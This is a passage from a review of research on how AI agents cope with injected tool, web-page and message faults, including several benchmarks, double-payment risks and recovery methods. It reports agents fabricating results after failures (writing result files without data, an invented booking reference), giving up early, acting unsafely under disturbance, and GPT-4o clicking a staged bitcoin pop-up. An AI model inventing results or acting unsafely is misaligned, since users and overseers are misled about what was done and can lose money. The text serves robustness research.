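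| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| No response | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Converts the result to the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
| Delay | Waits 30 seconds before replying | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

By duration, 91.3% of the faults in the mix are permanent, 8.0% are intermittent and 0.75% are transient. Permanent faults are probably overrepresented because developers file a report when a flight search never works, but just try again when it fails for two seconds. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile. The shares also don't measure how often tools fail.

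The injector makes the mix even more permanent in practice. Once it selects an intermittent fault, it holds that fault for about 4.3 calls on average, and on each of those calls the fault occurs with probability a:

a = 0.3 × (intermittent reports / permanent reports)

For explicit errors, a is 0.3 × 669/9,075 ≈ 0.022, so a selected intermittent error occurs only about 0.1 times on average before the injector drops it. The formula seems to count the number of intermittent reports twice. That number already determines how often the injector selects such a fault, and it doesn't indicate how often the fault should then occur. The median run under faults also had only two tool calls, which left little time for an intermittent fault to appear. Of the 1,905 faults that occurred, all but nine were permanent. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the brief faults for which retries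 are useful.

The experiment used 25 tasks, each with tools from one MCP server. It tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the harness of MCP-Bench, the benchmark whose method produced the tasks. Each combination of task, model and harness ran three times without the fault injector, three times with the injector in place but adding no faults, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. GPT-4o mini scored each completed run from 0 to 10.

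Injecting faults cut the average task completion score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Most of the loss came from worse answers, since 88% to 97% of runs still ended without a crash or timeout, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. The drop varied widely by task. Scores fell by 97% on a task about current video game trends, which needs live data, but by only 19% on unit conversions.

Much of this 60% drop reflects what happens to an agent without working tools, rather than how badly agents handle faults. MCP-Injector selects a fault at the agent's first tool call, applies it to every tool, and, if the fault is permanent, keeps it there for the rest of the run. In about two-thirds of cases, every call to every tool therefore returns an error. No agent could look up current game trends under those conditions, however well it handled errors. The lack of working tools explains why a task that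 needs live data suffered most, why a task the model can do from memory suffered least, and why runs with more faults didn't score lower than runs with few.

The scoring can also favor an agent that skips its tools over one that reports a fault. On a mapping task, one agent said it could not use the search tool and offered to try something else, which is about the best response available, but it scored 0. On a conversion task, another agent called no tools, did the calculations from memory and scored 9.3 for task completion. The judge marked that agent down in a separate category for tool use, and Iannillo and colleagues also report a corrected score that gives such answers no credit. The corrected score fell by 63%, and the uncorrected score fell by 58%.

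The paper's subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", but its result supports only the narrower claim that these two models showed no detectable difference under this fault profile. Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap was there without faults. Each model kept almost the same share of its normal score, with a difference of −0.009, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so the larger model could be substantially better or worse. More importantly, when every tool fails permanently, a more capable model has few ways to use its extra ability.

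Iannillo and colleagues also found evidence, which they treat as suggestive, that the harness matters more than the size of the model. LangChain runs finished most often under faults, and their scores fell 0.93 points less than scores on the MCP-Bench harness and 0.84 points less than scores on OpenAI's. Only the 0.93-point difference is statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.048). LangChain agents also called fewer tools than MCP-Bench agents, so they met 2.3 faults per run, compared with 8.6.

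### Faults in the model's own replies

AgentChaos examines the role of an agent's design by injecting faults in a different place. It has 65 fault settings. Of these, 48 combine one of six fault types (errors, timeouts, empty replies, truncated replies, garbled characters and wrong formats) with one of two targets (the model's text or its tool calls) and one of four schedules. Another eight combine several faults, and nine vary where in the run the fault occurs. According to the project's website, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the four schedules are a single fault, a fault on every call, a 30% chance of a fault on each call, and a burst that hits the first three calls.

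The developers tested five agent systems, four of them on HumanEval (a set of short programming problems) and other standard benchmarks. The table below gives the average percentage-point drop in HumanEval success over all fault settings.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
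| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

With every model, MapCoder lost more than twice as much as most of the other systems. It is a pipeline in which one agent plans, another writes code and another fixes it, so a damaged plan affects every later step. The other systems let agents debate or revise their work over several rounds. The gap is good evidence that a system's design can matter more than which of these four models it uses.

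The website's own figures contradict its stronger claim that the ranking of the systems is identical for all four models. EvoMAC was the most robust system with Claude but the second most fragile with the other three models. Only MapCoder had the same rank with all four models, in last place.

AgentChaos also reports that truncated replies did the most harm, although server errors look more serious. An agent system usually notices an error and tries again, but it can mistake a truncated plan for a complete one. Automatic methods for diagnosing faults identified truncation correctly only 4.3% of the time. These findings fit the results from AgentCheck and ChaosLLM, even though AgentChaos damages the model's output rather than the tool's.

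### Faults with a known way out

A low score is little evidence about an agent when the injected fault makes success impossible. Two benchmarks use faults that leave the agent a chance to finish the task.

In *ResiliBench*, Ao, Min and colleagues gave each tool call a base success probability of 0.8, the same rate as in the calculation for Ana's booking. They built 5,040 tasks around 30 simulated tools and allowed ten conversational turns per task. Seven models succeeded on an average of 51.4% of the tasks when given only the essential information. Instructions to reason step by step made no real difference (50.8%), but a detailed plan, calculated to maximize the chance of success with unreliable tools, raised the average to 62.1%. These figures compare prompts at a single failure rate, so they don't measure how much the failures themselves lowered the success rate.

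When the plan contained mistakes, such as missing steps or wrong parameters, GPT-4o mini fell from 67.7% with the good plan to 62.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1% to 20.0%. A model that follows instructions closely might do better with a user's good plan and worse with a flawed one. If so, two users with the same unreliable tools could get quite different results because of their instructions.

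Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, made sure that every fault had a solution. They began with tasks whose tools worked, added a fault, and then ran a recovery path automatically to confirm that it still led to the right answer. Human reviewers checked the tasks as well. The resulting benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks and five kinds of fault. The averages over the twelve model configurations they tested were:

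- 58% when the tool returned the right answer in an unexpected format.
- 42% when the tool no longer matched its documentation.
- 33% when the tool timed out or crashed.
- 32% when several tools gave incomplete or conflicting evidence.
- 26% when a correct call lost or changed some of its arguments on the way to the tool.

The best model overall, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 45.3%. Tian and colleagues injected each kind of fault only into tasks that suited it, so some of the difference between the five averages may come from the tasks rather than the faults. Their score for timeouts and crashes was low, whereas Gupta's agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts. But Gupta's tasks were simpler, and a plain retry was enough to get past the timeouts, while Tian and colleagues sometimes required the agent to find another tool or reject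 an incomplete result.

To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues ran five models on 200 of the tasks under four conditions. The models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher with working tools than with faulty ones, so the faults caused most of the difficulty. After a failure, ten more rounds raised a model's score by only 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with hints.

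Tian and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is diagnosis, because agents can often get past a fault once they know what it is. The comparison with extra rounds makes this fairly convincing, since it shows that the models didn't just need more time. Some doubt remains because the paper describes the hints in one place as brief explanations of the problem and in another as "recovery hints". If a hint also told the agent what to do next, some of the improvement came from that advice and not from the diagnosis.

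## Injecting network and page failures into web tasks

Many agents look for flights as Ana would, by opening the airline's website in a browser, reading the page and clicking, because they have no search function to call. These agents encounter faults on the page, such as an error message in place of the list of flights, a button that does nothing, or a banner over the booking form. A person would usually reload the page. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) tested in *WAREX* whether agents do the same, and whether a short instruction to reload would help.

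### How WAREX replaces a page

WAREX uses mitmproxy, an open-source program that sits on the network between the browser and the website. Websites normally encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, so a program in the middle can't read it. WAREX gets around this by splitting the connection in two. If Ana's agent opened the airline's page, the steps would be:

1. The browser sends its request to the proxy, because the researchers have changed its connection settings.
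2. The proxy presents its own certificate in place of the airline's. The browser accepts it because the researchers have told the machine to trust certificates from the proxy.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and passes it to the real site over a second encrypted connection.
4. A script checks the response against its rules and either leaves it alone or replaces it with a fault.
5. The proxy encrypts the result and sends it to the browser.

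The rules set the type of fault and its frequency. The script can target an exact web address or a pattern of addresses, and inject the fault on the third visit, on every third visit, or a fixed number of times at random. The method doesn't change the agent's code, the benchmark's code or the website, so it also works on live sites. Running the proxy without faults left success rates about the same and made tasks roughly 10% slower.

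### Three benchmarks with GPT-4o

Kara and colleagues ran three agents, all with GPT-4o. SteP attempted 660 tasks from WebArena, a set of synthetic sites that includes a shop and a forum. A basic demonstration agent attempted the 112 tasks of REAL, which uses replicas of sites such as Amazon and Uber. WebVoyager's own agent attempted 643 tasks on 15 live websites. The experiment didn't vary anything the agents had stored about a user. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) finds the same omission in three other tests of changed interfaces.

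For a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and then showed an error page. For a server error, it returned code 500. In some further runs, the researchers added an instruction to refresh the page. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
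| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

Network errors cost WebVoyager 40 points and WebArena fewer than 9, though WebArena's agent still lost 70% of its successes.

The agents failed in different ways. On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2, and on REAL from 18.6 to 6.3, because the agents quickly declared the task infeasible. WebVoyager's runs got longer, from 17.1 steps to 24.4. Its harness sends the agent to Google when a page shows an error, which helps when one website is broken and probably explains why server errors did so much less damage there. It doesn't help when the connection itself seems to be down. The longer runs fit better with an agent that kept trying things that didn't work than with Kara and colleagues' suggestion that it realized Google was out of reach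 and gave up.

A third fault delayed a page's JavaScript, the code that makes buttons and menus work, by ten seconds. This barely affected results on WebVoyager, whose live sites load so many scripts that delaying five of them matters little. The program that drives the browser also seems to matter. Delays of more than 5 seconds clearly hurt the two agents that used Playwright, while WebVoyager's agent, which used Selenium, got worse only after 30 seconds.

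WAREX can also stage attacks. When a pop-up on REAL offered free bitcoin, GPT-4o clicked to accept it in 109 of the 112 tasks.

### One instruction to refresh

The added instruction tells the agent that slow pages, timeouts and server errors may be temporary, and to reload the page "rather than using Google". On WebVoyager, this raised the success rate under network errors from 2% to 41%, one point below the rate without faults. GPT-4o could evidently do these tasks and get past the fault, but it lacked a sensible default response, and the harness had supplied a bad one. The 2% success rate therefore greatly understated the model's ability.

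On WebArena, the agent recovered only about two-fifths of its lost performance. Its runs still averaged 6.4 steps, half the normal length, so it was apparently giving up early on many tasks.

On REAL, the instruction barely changed success, which went from five tasks to four, but the average run grew from 6.3 steps to 19.0, about as long as a run without faults. The agent stopped quitting but didn't succeed more often, which looks more like a lack of ability than a lack of instruction. This isn't proof, because Kara and colleagues don't state how often they injected the network and server errors. If the error page kept coming back, or if reloading used up too many of the 25 steps allowed, a capable agent would have failed too.

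The same instruction also had uneven effects on other models. On REAL, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that can read screenshots, reloaded pages 90 times under server errors but only twice under network errors, although the instruction mentions both. The text-only GPT-OSS reloaded 107 times under server errors and 42 times under network errors. An agent can follow the instruction only if it recognizes the page as an error the instruction covers.

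According to the paper's text, the instruction improved WebVoyager's success under server errors by 0.25%, but the appendix table shows a rise from 30% to 41%. The 30% is probably right, because the text also describes a 1.4-fold drop from 42%, but the 41% is in doubt. The table also gives the same success rate and average output (755 tokens, the word pieces a model writes) for WebVoyager with the instruction under server errors and under network errors. This may be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, the striking recovery from network errors could also be wrong.

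Refreshing isn't always safe advice either, since it can repeat a payment that has already gone through, just as retrying a tool call can.

The journal version, *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2026), also fine-tunes Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on recorded runs in which an agent recovered from a failure. It reports an 88.9% relative improvement in the model's error recovery rate. A rise from 9% to 17% would fit that figure, as would one from 45% to 85%, so readers can infer little from it alone about how reliable the trained model is. The improvement does suggest that training can correct part of the weakness.

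### When refreshing can't help

The 2025 experiments used a model from 2024. Newer models do much better on ordinary web tasks but still have trouble when a page stays blocked. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on barriers that last for the whole task, such as deleted pages, paywalls, login walls, rate limits and server outages. Refreshing the page doesn't remove these barriers, so an agent that only refreshed would waste its steps.

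Each of 225 requests has three versions. In the first, the page opens normally. In the second, the page is blocked, but a legitimate copy or a different edition exists elsewhere. In the third, only misleading look-alikes are available, and the agent should say so and name the barrier. Average success was 89.4% on open pages and 43.7% on blocked ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

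Blocked pages are only part of the reason for the drop. An agent also fails if it finds the right figure in an earlier edition but doesn't mention that the edition is different. Liu and colleagues also built the search engine so that look-alikes rank highest. On recordings of 180 real barriers, where the proper source was often easier to find, average success was 63.4%.

Their test of added guidance is a rough modern counterpart to the refresh instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 57.8% of blocked requests with a plain prompt and on 70.7% when the prompt included rules about access and a checklist for the final report. It succeeded on only 59.8% when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose harness. Some of the gain from the added guidance must come from telling the agent what a good report contains, which is close to telling it how it will be scored. But the guidance also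 helped the search, because the share of cases in which the agent found a legitimate source rose from 52.0% to 62.7%, and that measure doesn't depend on whether the agent declared a different edition. Even so, the model did far better on open pages (96.9%) than on blocked ones.

### Moved buttons, pop-ups and changed clicks

A page can also load properly but behave unexpectedly. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and made six altered versions of each. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and measured the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly. The table gives averages over the models.

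| Version of the website | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54% |
| Redundant and hidden elements in the page's code | 50% |
| Text resized, elements rotated or moved | 46% |
| Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double-click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double-click, with no notice | 26% |

Graduate students in computer science passed every checkpoint in every version and needed about three extra steps at most, so the altered sites remained usable. The double-click rule hurt agents' performance by far the most, but it is the most unusual of the six changes. As in AgentNoiseBench, the different kinds of disturbance have no common measure of severity.

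The notice about double-clicking is similar to the refresh instruction, except that it appears on the page. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 28.9% to 39.0% but barely changed GLM-4.6V's, which went from 20.5% to 20.8%. Even with the notice, Claude stayed well below the 55.0% it scored on the unchanged sites.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and compared harnesses more directly. It tested seven agents on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 kinds of disturbance. Six agents used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's computer-use agent, used Claude Opus 4.8. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three runs (pass@3).

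Every agent did worse with disturbances, losing between 13.8% and 78.6% of its clean score. On the web, the Self-Operating Computer agent fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the WebVoyager agent, with the same model, fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The choice of harness therefore made a much larger difference than the disturbances. On phones, two agents each completed 14 of the 35 tasks under clean conditions, but with disturbances one completed nine and the other, AppAgent, completed three. The samples are small, but the gap is hard to attribute to the model, since both agents used GPT-5.5.

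Wu and colleagues sorted the disturbances into four groups. Scores fell by 35.3% with timing problems such as delays and interruptions, 26.7% with misleading or contradictory content, 23.1% with controls that respond unexpectedly, and 16.0% with changes in appearance. This partly agrees with StressWeb, where changing what the agent sees also did less harm than changing what its clicks do. The limit of ten steps per run may have exaggerated the effect of some disturbances, since closing two pop-ups can use two of those steps. However, the people who tried a sample of the disturbed tasks finished them all within the limit.

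The disturbances also made agents less safe. The share of runs without an unsafe action or consequence fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Anthropic's agent and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. A success rate alone does not measure this, because a run can do harm whether or not it completes the task.

The evidence from desktop programs is weaker. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine disturbances to the 369 tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, but most of the models tested completed so few undisturbed tasks that their scores could not fall far. GPT-4o, for example, completed 5.4%. The best existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2%, which fell to 10.3% with pop-ups and 11.7% with a different screen resolution.

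Losing the network hardly hurt the agent (22.0% success), in sharp contrast to the WAREX results, probably because much desktop work doesn't need a connection. A login check cut its success to 10.5%, but the agent didn't know the password, so some of those tasks may have been impossible. Sun and colleagues then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B further and had it both choose actions and, in a separate role, watch for such problems and request a reset of the environment when needed. The retrained agent reached 20.2% under login checks. Part of that gain may come from resets that remove the fault, which is reasonable for a harness to do but isn't the same as coping with the fault.

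Researchers have also begun to inject interruptions into phone tasks while they are running. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) uses the agent's own model to write permission requests and notifications that suit whichever app is open. This makes the pop-ups realistic, but agents with different models face different pop-ups, so a gap between their scores may partly reflect which model wrote the more distracting ones. *AndroidReality* (2026) instead tries to trace each failure to a stage of the loop between agent and phone, which would help distinguish an agent that misread the screen from one whose tap never registered.

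## How agents recover from a fault or pass it on

A check that looks only for a confirmed reservation fails an agent that truthfully tells Ana it couldn't book, but may pass one that paid for her flight twice. So a success rate is a poor guide to what an agent did after a fault. The table shows six ways an agent might respond to a fault while booking Ana's flight.

| Response | What the agent does for Ana | When it causes trouble |
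|---|---|---|
| Retry | The search times out, so the agent runs it again. | The fault is permanent, or the call was a payment that had already gone through. |
| Change of plan | The airline's search stays down, so the agent uses a travel site. | The site sells the ticket on worse terms. |
| Question to the user | The €84 fare has gone, so the agent asks Ana whether €97 is acceptable. | The €97 fare sells out before she answers. |
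| Surrender | The agent tells Ana that it could not book, and why. | A second attempt would have worked. |
| Invented result | The confirmation tool fails, and the agent makes up a booking reference. | Ana has no ticket and doesn't know it. |
| Wrong data carried forward | The search omits the €84 flight, and the agent books the one at €97. | Ana overpays, and the wrong price may also end up in her stored notes. |

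Giving up can be the right response even though it scores badly. In one small set of tasks in *AgentFaultBench* (2026), a GPT model and a Claude model each completed all 12 fault-free runs and left all 12 faulty runs safely incomplete. Gupta describes a less defensible case, in which agents abandoned tasks after rate-limit errors instead of retrying. He also saw agents carry errors from changed data formats into later tool calls, but he doesn't report how often either happened.

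Agents sometimes invent results when a fault blocks them. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) had a coding agent fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it. When the service refused access, the agent should have reported the problem, but it wrote a result file anyway in two of six runs with one small open model and in three of six with a larger one. It had never received the data, so it must have made up the contents. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) studies the same behaviour with 30 tasks and nine types of fault, such as a locked database or a file the agent isn't allowed to read. Every task has another route to the answer and a result that a program can check, so it is possible to tell a real recovery from an invented one.

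### Retrying and finding another route

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, each retry of a transient fault succeeds with probability 0.5, so at least one of three retries succeeds 87.5% of the time. After a persistent fault, the agent must find another tool, find other data, or admit that the result is unavailable.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, compared these situations directly using ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. They listed every valid sequence of tool calls for each task in advance, so they could tell whether an agent had found a real alternative. They ran the tasks without faults and with four kinds of fault. Each fault returned either an error message or a wrong value with no warning, and affected either the first call to a tool or every call.

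Among runs that encountered a fault, their recovery rate is the share in which the agent retried successfully, took another valid route, or stopped when no route existed. It has no category for asking the user. The table gives averages for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when the prompt included a warning that tools might fail. The silent-fault figures are calculated from the gaps Zhu and colleagues report.

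| Recovery rate | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Silent wrong value | 28% | 18% |

Agents were good at repeating a failed call but much worse at replanning. They did best when the broken tool had a simple substitute. They did worse when there was no substitute and the right response to a permanent fault was to stop, and also when the task had many interacting routes.

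The warning in the prompt made a large difference. When the first call returned an error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49.0% of tasks without the warning and 75.5% with it, close to its 77.0% without faults. When the first call silently returned a wrong value, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 6.75% to 43.25%. Most models still did badly on silent faults, but Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that prompting doesn't address the weakness is too strong. They describe using the warning only in runs with faults, so the experiment can't show whether the warning also makes agents distrust tools that work.

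They also report that a tenfold increase in model size raised ordinary task success by 17.9 points but the recovery rate by only 4.9. The comparison used six open models from several developers, so differences in training may explain part of this result.

Some ToolMaze failures may come from its harness. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, reports that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept them all in the conversation. The model then read the unexecuted calls as if they had run. This flaw could lower scores with or without injected faults, and it could make a model appear to invent results when the harness caused the error.

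Gupta's ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), compared with 35 of 52 (67%) for his Reflexion agents, which reviewed their own mistakes. The Reflexion agents also made more extra tool calls per fault (1.8 against 1.2). Gupta concludes that ReAct's simpler retry logic is better.

ReAct's 14-point lead over Reflexion is within sampling error. If every fault is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in Reflexion's favour to 31 in ReAct's. The faults came from only 20 tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger. The counts also seem to include only faults with an error message, so they don't show whether self-review helps an agent notice wrong data.

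### Paying twice

Suppose the agent pays for Ana's flight and the airline charges €84, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the payment had never reached the airline.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list three ways to act on such an unknown outcome, each of which can go wrong:

- The agent pays again, and Ana pays twice if the first payment went through.
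- The agent assumes success, and Ana has no ticket if it didn't.
- The agent requests a refund, which may return money that Ana never paid.

The usual protection against the double payment is idempotency. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same result as doing it once. Assigning Ana seat 12A is idempotent, but charging her €84 isn't. Engineers can make a payment safe to repeat by giving it a key:

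1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a unique key for this payment and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the payment request.
3. The payment service stores the key along with the charge.
4. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't charge again.

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate purchases only if the service supports them and the harness reuses the same key when it retries. If the model starts over after a timeout and chooses a different flight, the harness may treat this as a new purchase and give it a new key. Trofimov and Novikov warn that when an unpredictable system repeats a step, it may produce a different action rather than a duplicate.

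Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured which problems idempotency keys solve. The full version of his harness used these keys and kept a ledger, a lasting record of each action it was about to take and each one it had completed. After a crash, it also checked with the target system whether the action had happened, a step called reconciliation. Xu compared this harness with three simpler versions and with versions that each lacked one part of the protection. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket, and moving a case to a new status.

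He injected ten classes of fault in 7,513 trials on Windows and another 7,513 on Linux. The table gives results per platform. Crashes and repeated requests caused the repeated actions. The unclear outcomes came from crashes that happened after the action but before the harness had recorded it.

| Version of the harness | Repeated actions | Outcome left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simple versions | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
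| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

The first row is expected, since the simple versions had nothing to stop a repeat. The main result, in the second row, is that without reconciliation no action happened twice, but the harness never determined whether the interrupted action had happened. Ana wouldn't be charged twice, but she wouldn't know whether she had a ticket.

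This result depends partly on the design of Xu's harness, which reports an unfinished action as unclear instead of sending it again. Trofimov and Novikov count an idempotent retry among the ways to resolve an unknown outcome. If a payment service answers a repeated idempotency key with the original receipt, one retry confirms the payment without charging the customer again. Reconciliation is therefore essential only when the harness can't safely resend the request or the reply doesn't show what happened the first time.

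A follow-up experiment came closer to Ana's case, because Xu let the action succeed and then dropped or delayed the reply. The simple versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none. In 34 of those 66 trials, the harness updated the same ticket twice, which is less serious than a double payment because the ticket may end up with the same value. In the other 32, it added a second alert. The remaining 34 of the 100 trials were status changes, and none happened twice because the target first checked that the case still had its old status. An airline could protect Ana in the same way by accepting a payment only while her booking is marked "unpaid".

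The protection slows the agent down. On Linux, the full version handled 42 actions per second, while the simplest handled 319. On Windows, the protection added about 0.09 seconds to the median action, which would hardly matter to a booking agent that waits seconds for each model reply. A more serious problem appeared when Xu made the harness's own record-keeping fail. In 75 of 100 such trials, the harness left the action unresolved because it does not mark an action as complete without evidence.

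Xu's study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its thousands of trials reuse 96 model replies from 24 cases, which Xu recorded before injecting any faults. The results therefore describe the harness and don't show what a model would do after seeing the error.

Idempotency also doesn't help when every call succeeds once but the combination is wrong. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings go through. The agent then notices it has overspent and cancels the hotel, which leaves the traveller with a non-refundable flight. It would be better to get quotes or place temporary holds, check the total, and then pay.

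A harness often can't tell which tools are safe to retry or which offer such holds. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. Many tools carry labels about their behaviour, but the labels are coarse and can't fully express any of the guarantees the researchers consider necessary.

If a tool offers no guarantee, the harness can check the result itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests this on two office tasks. In one, the agent must send a new customer exactly one welcome message. In the other, it must record an invoice with every required field, so checking that a record exists isn't enough. In Ana's case, the harness would look up her itinerary after the timeout and pay again only if it found no paid ticket. This makes a double charge less likely, but one could still happen if the first payment was delayed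 and went through after the check.

### The same error in a different place

A model reads its work so far as a conversation, in which an error normally appears as the result of a tool call. Woo and colleagues tested whether the same error leads to different behaviour when it appears elsewhere. Across two studies they used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error:

- After a temporary failure, the model should repeat the call.
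- After an error that names a wrong value, it should correct the value and call again.
- After a refusal that it can't fix, it should stop and tell the user.

In the main part of the first study, five of the six models repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases when the error appeared in its usual place. Woo and colleagues then removed the failed call and described the failure in a note attached to the user's request. With this change, the same five models almost always chose correctly on errors they could recover from. A sentence of advice also helped most models, but where the error appeared still mattered for several of them when the advice was the same.

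Removing the failed call also made Llama models keep calling tools after errors they couldn't fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the usual format but in only 2% with the failed call removed. Stronger wording didn't help the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which called tools again in all 60 cases despite the instruction "Do not call any tool again." Keeping the failed call and putting the note in a new user message after it raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of correct stops to 100%.

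This format also worked better than the usual one on 30 points taken from real coding sessions. The share of correct next actions rose from about 21% to 56% for one model and from 23% to 58% for another. Because the note told the model what to do, these scores measure how well a model follows advice about an error, not whether it could have diagnosed the error alone.

In practice, a harness, the program that runs the model, has to identify the type of error before it can give advice. Woo and colleagues built their format into a harness and tested it on ToolMaze. Success on faults with an error message rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones, although the harness gave the correct advice for only 30% of the errors. A version that was given the type of every injected fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. Better error labels from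 tools could therefore help more than better placement. On the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the new format made no measurable difference.

In the coding test where the agent was refused access, it reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new format and invented no results. This is encouraging, but the runs covered only six tasks and two models.

For temporary failures, the advice is that a retry "is expected to succeed", which could lead an agent to pay twice. The program can't determine whether a tool is safe to call again, so Woo and colleagues recommend limiting the advice to tools that only read data or have protection against duplicates. Several popular agent libraries include error handlers, such as a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, but Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these handlers.

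### Catching wrong data without an error message

A silent fault produces no error message, so the harness has to look for signs that the data are wrong. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), the harness attaches a note to a suspicious result, naming the problem and the tools that might help. According to Woo and colleagues' summary, this raised success on difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

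The harness in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* checks a suspicious result again before it warns the model. This works well if only the first call was wrong, but if the tool returns the same wrong value every time, the harness can at best warn the model.

Some silent faults leave nothing for the agent to notice. For example, only another source could reveal that the €84 flight is missing from Ana's list. *SSCBench* (2026) makes a related criticism of fault-injection tests. Two agents can receive the same wrong value and fail in the same way, although only one later saw data that contradicted it. Combining the two cases in one failure rate treats both agents as equally at fault. The silent corruption in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which can change a number by 20% to 60% or drop an item from a list, affects only one call, so an agent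 can recover by checking again if it has some reason to do so.

### Errors in messages between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's mistake becomes another's input. Suppose one agent searches for Ana's flight, another checks the result and a third pays. If the message to the checker is missing the line with the €84 flight, the checker may approve the €97 fare and pass it to the payer, which has no reason to search again.

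Zhou and colleagues found in *When Messages Go Wrong* that many such failures gave no immediate signal. They also compared three ways to organize the agents. In the sequential design, a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision-maker passed messages down a line. The flat design added a direct message from the worker to the decision-maker. In the hierarchical design, a supervisor gave the worker a task and got the result back.

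Across 15,882 injected faults, 80.2% of runs failed. The flat design succeeded in 53.0% of faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential design and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Almost all of this advantage came from faults in the worker's final report, with the flat design doing about 66 percentage points better when that report was lost. The designs were within one percentage point of each other when the fault occurred earlier.

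The flat design did better because it sent two copies of the report and the injector damaged only one. In a smaller test where the fault reached every copy, the flat design failed in all 18 runs, as the sequential one did. The result supports sending important information by two independent routes, but it doesn't show that flat teams are better in general. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, compared with 19% to 27% for switching to the flat design.

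The very low success rates also reflect strict scoring, since some tasks required supporting evidence along with the answer. One run on a Reddit task produced the correct final answer but counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence were missing. By the same standard, a correct booking for Ana would count as a failure if the message about it left out the search results.

Agents often recovered when they could look at the source again. In 110 runs on website administration tasks, the injector removed a table that a tool had returned. The agents later received another table in 82 of these runs and succeeded in 74 of those 82. The other 28 runs all failed. An agent that can repeat Ana's search may therefore recover a lost result, but a payment agent without a search tool can't.

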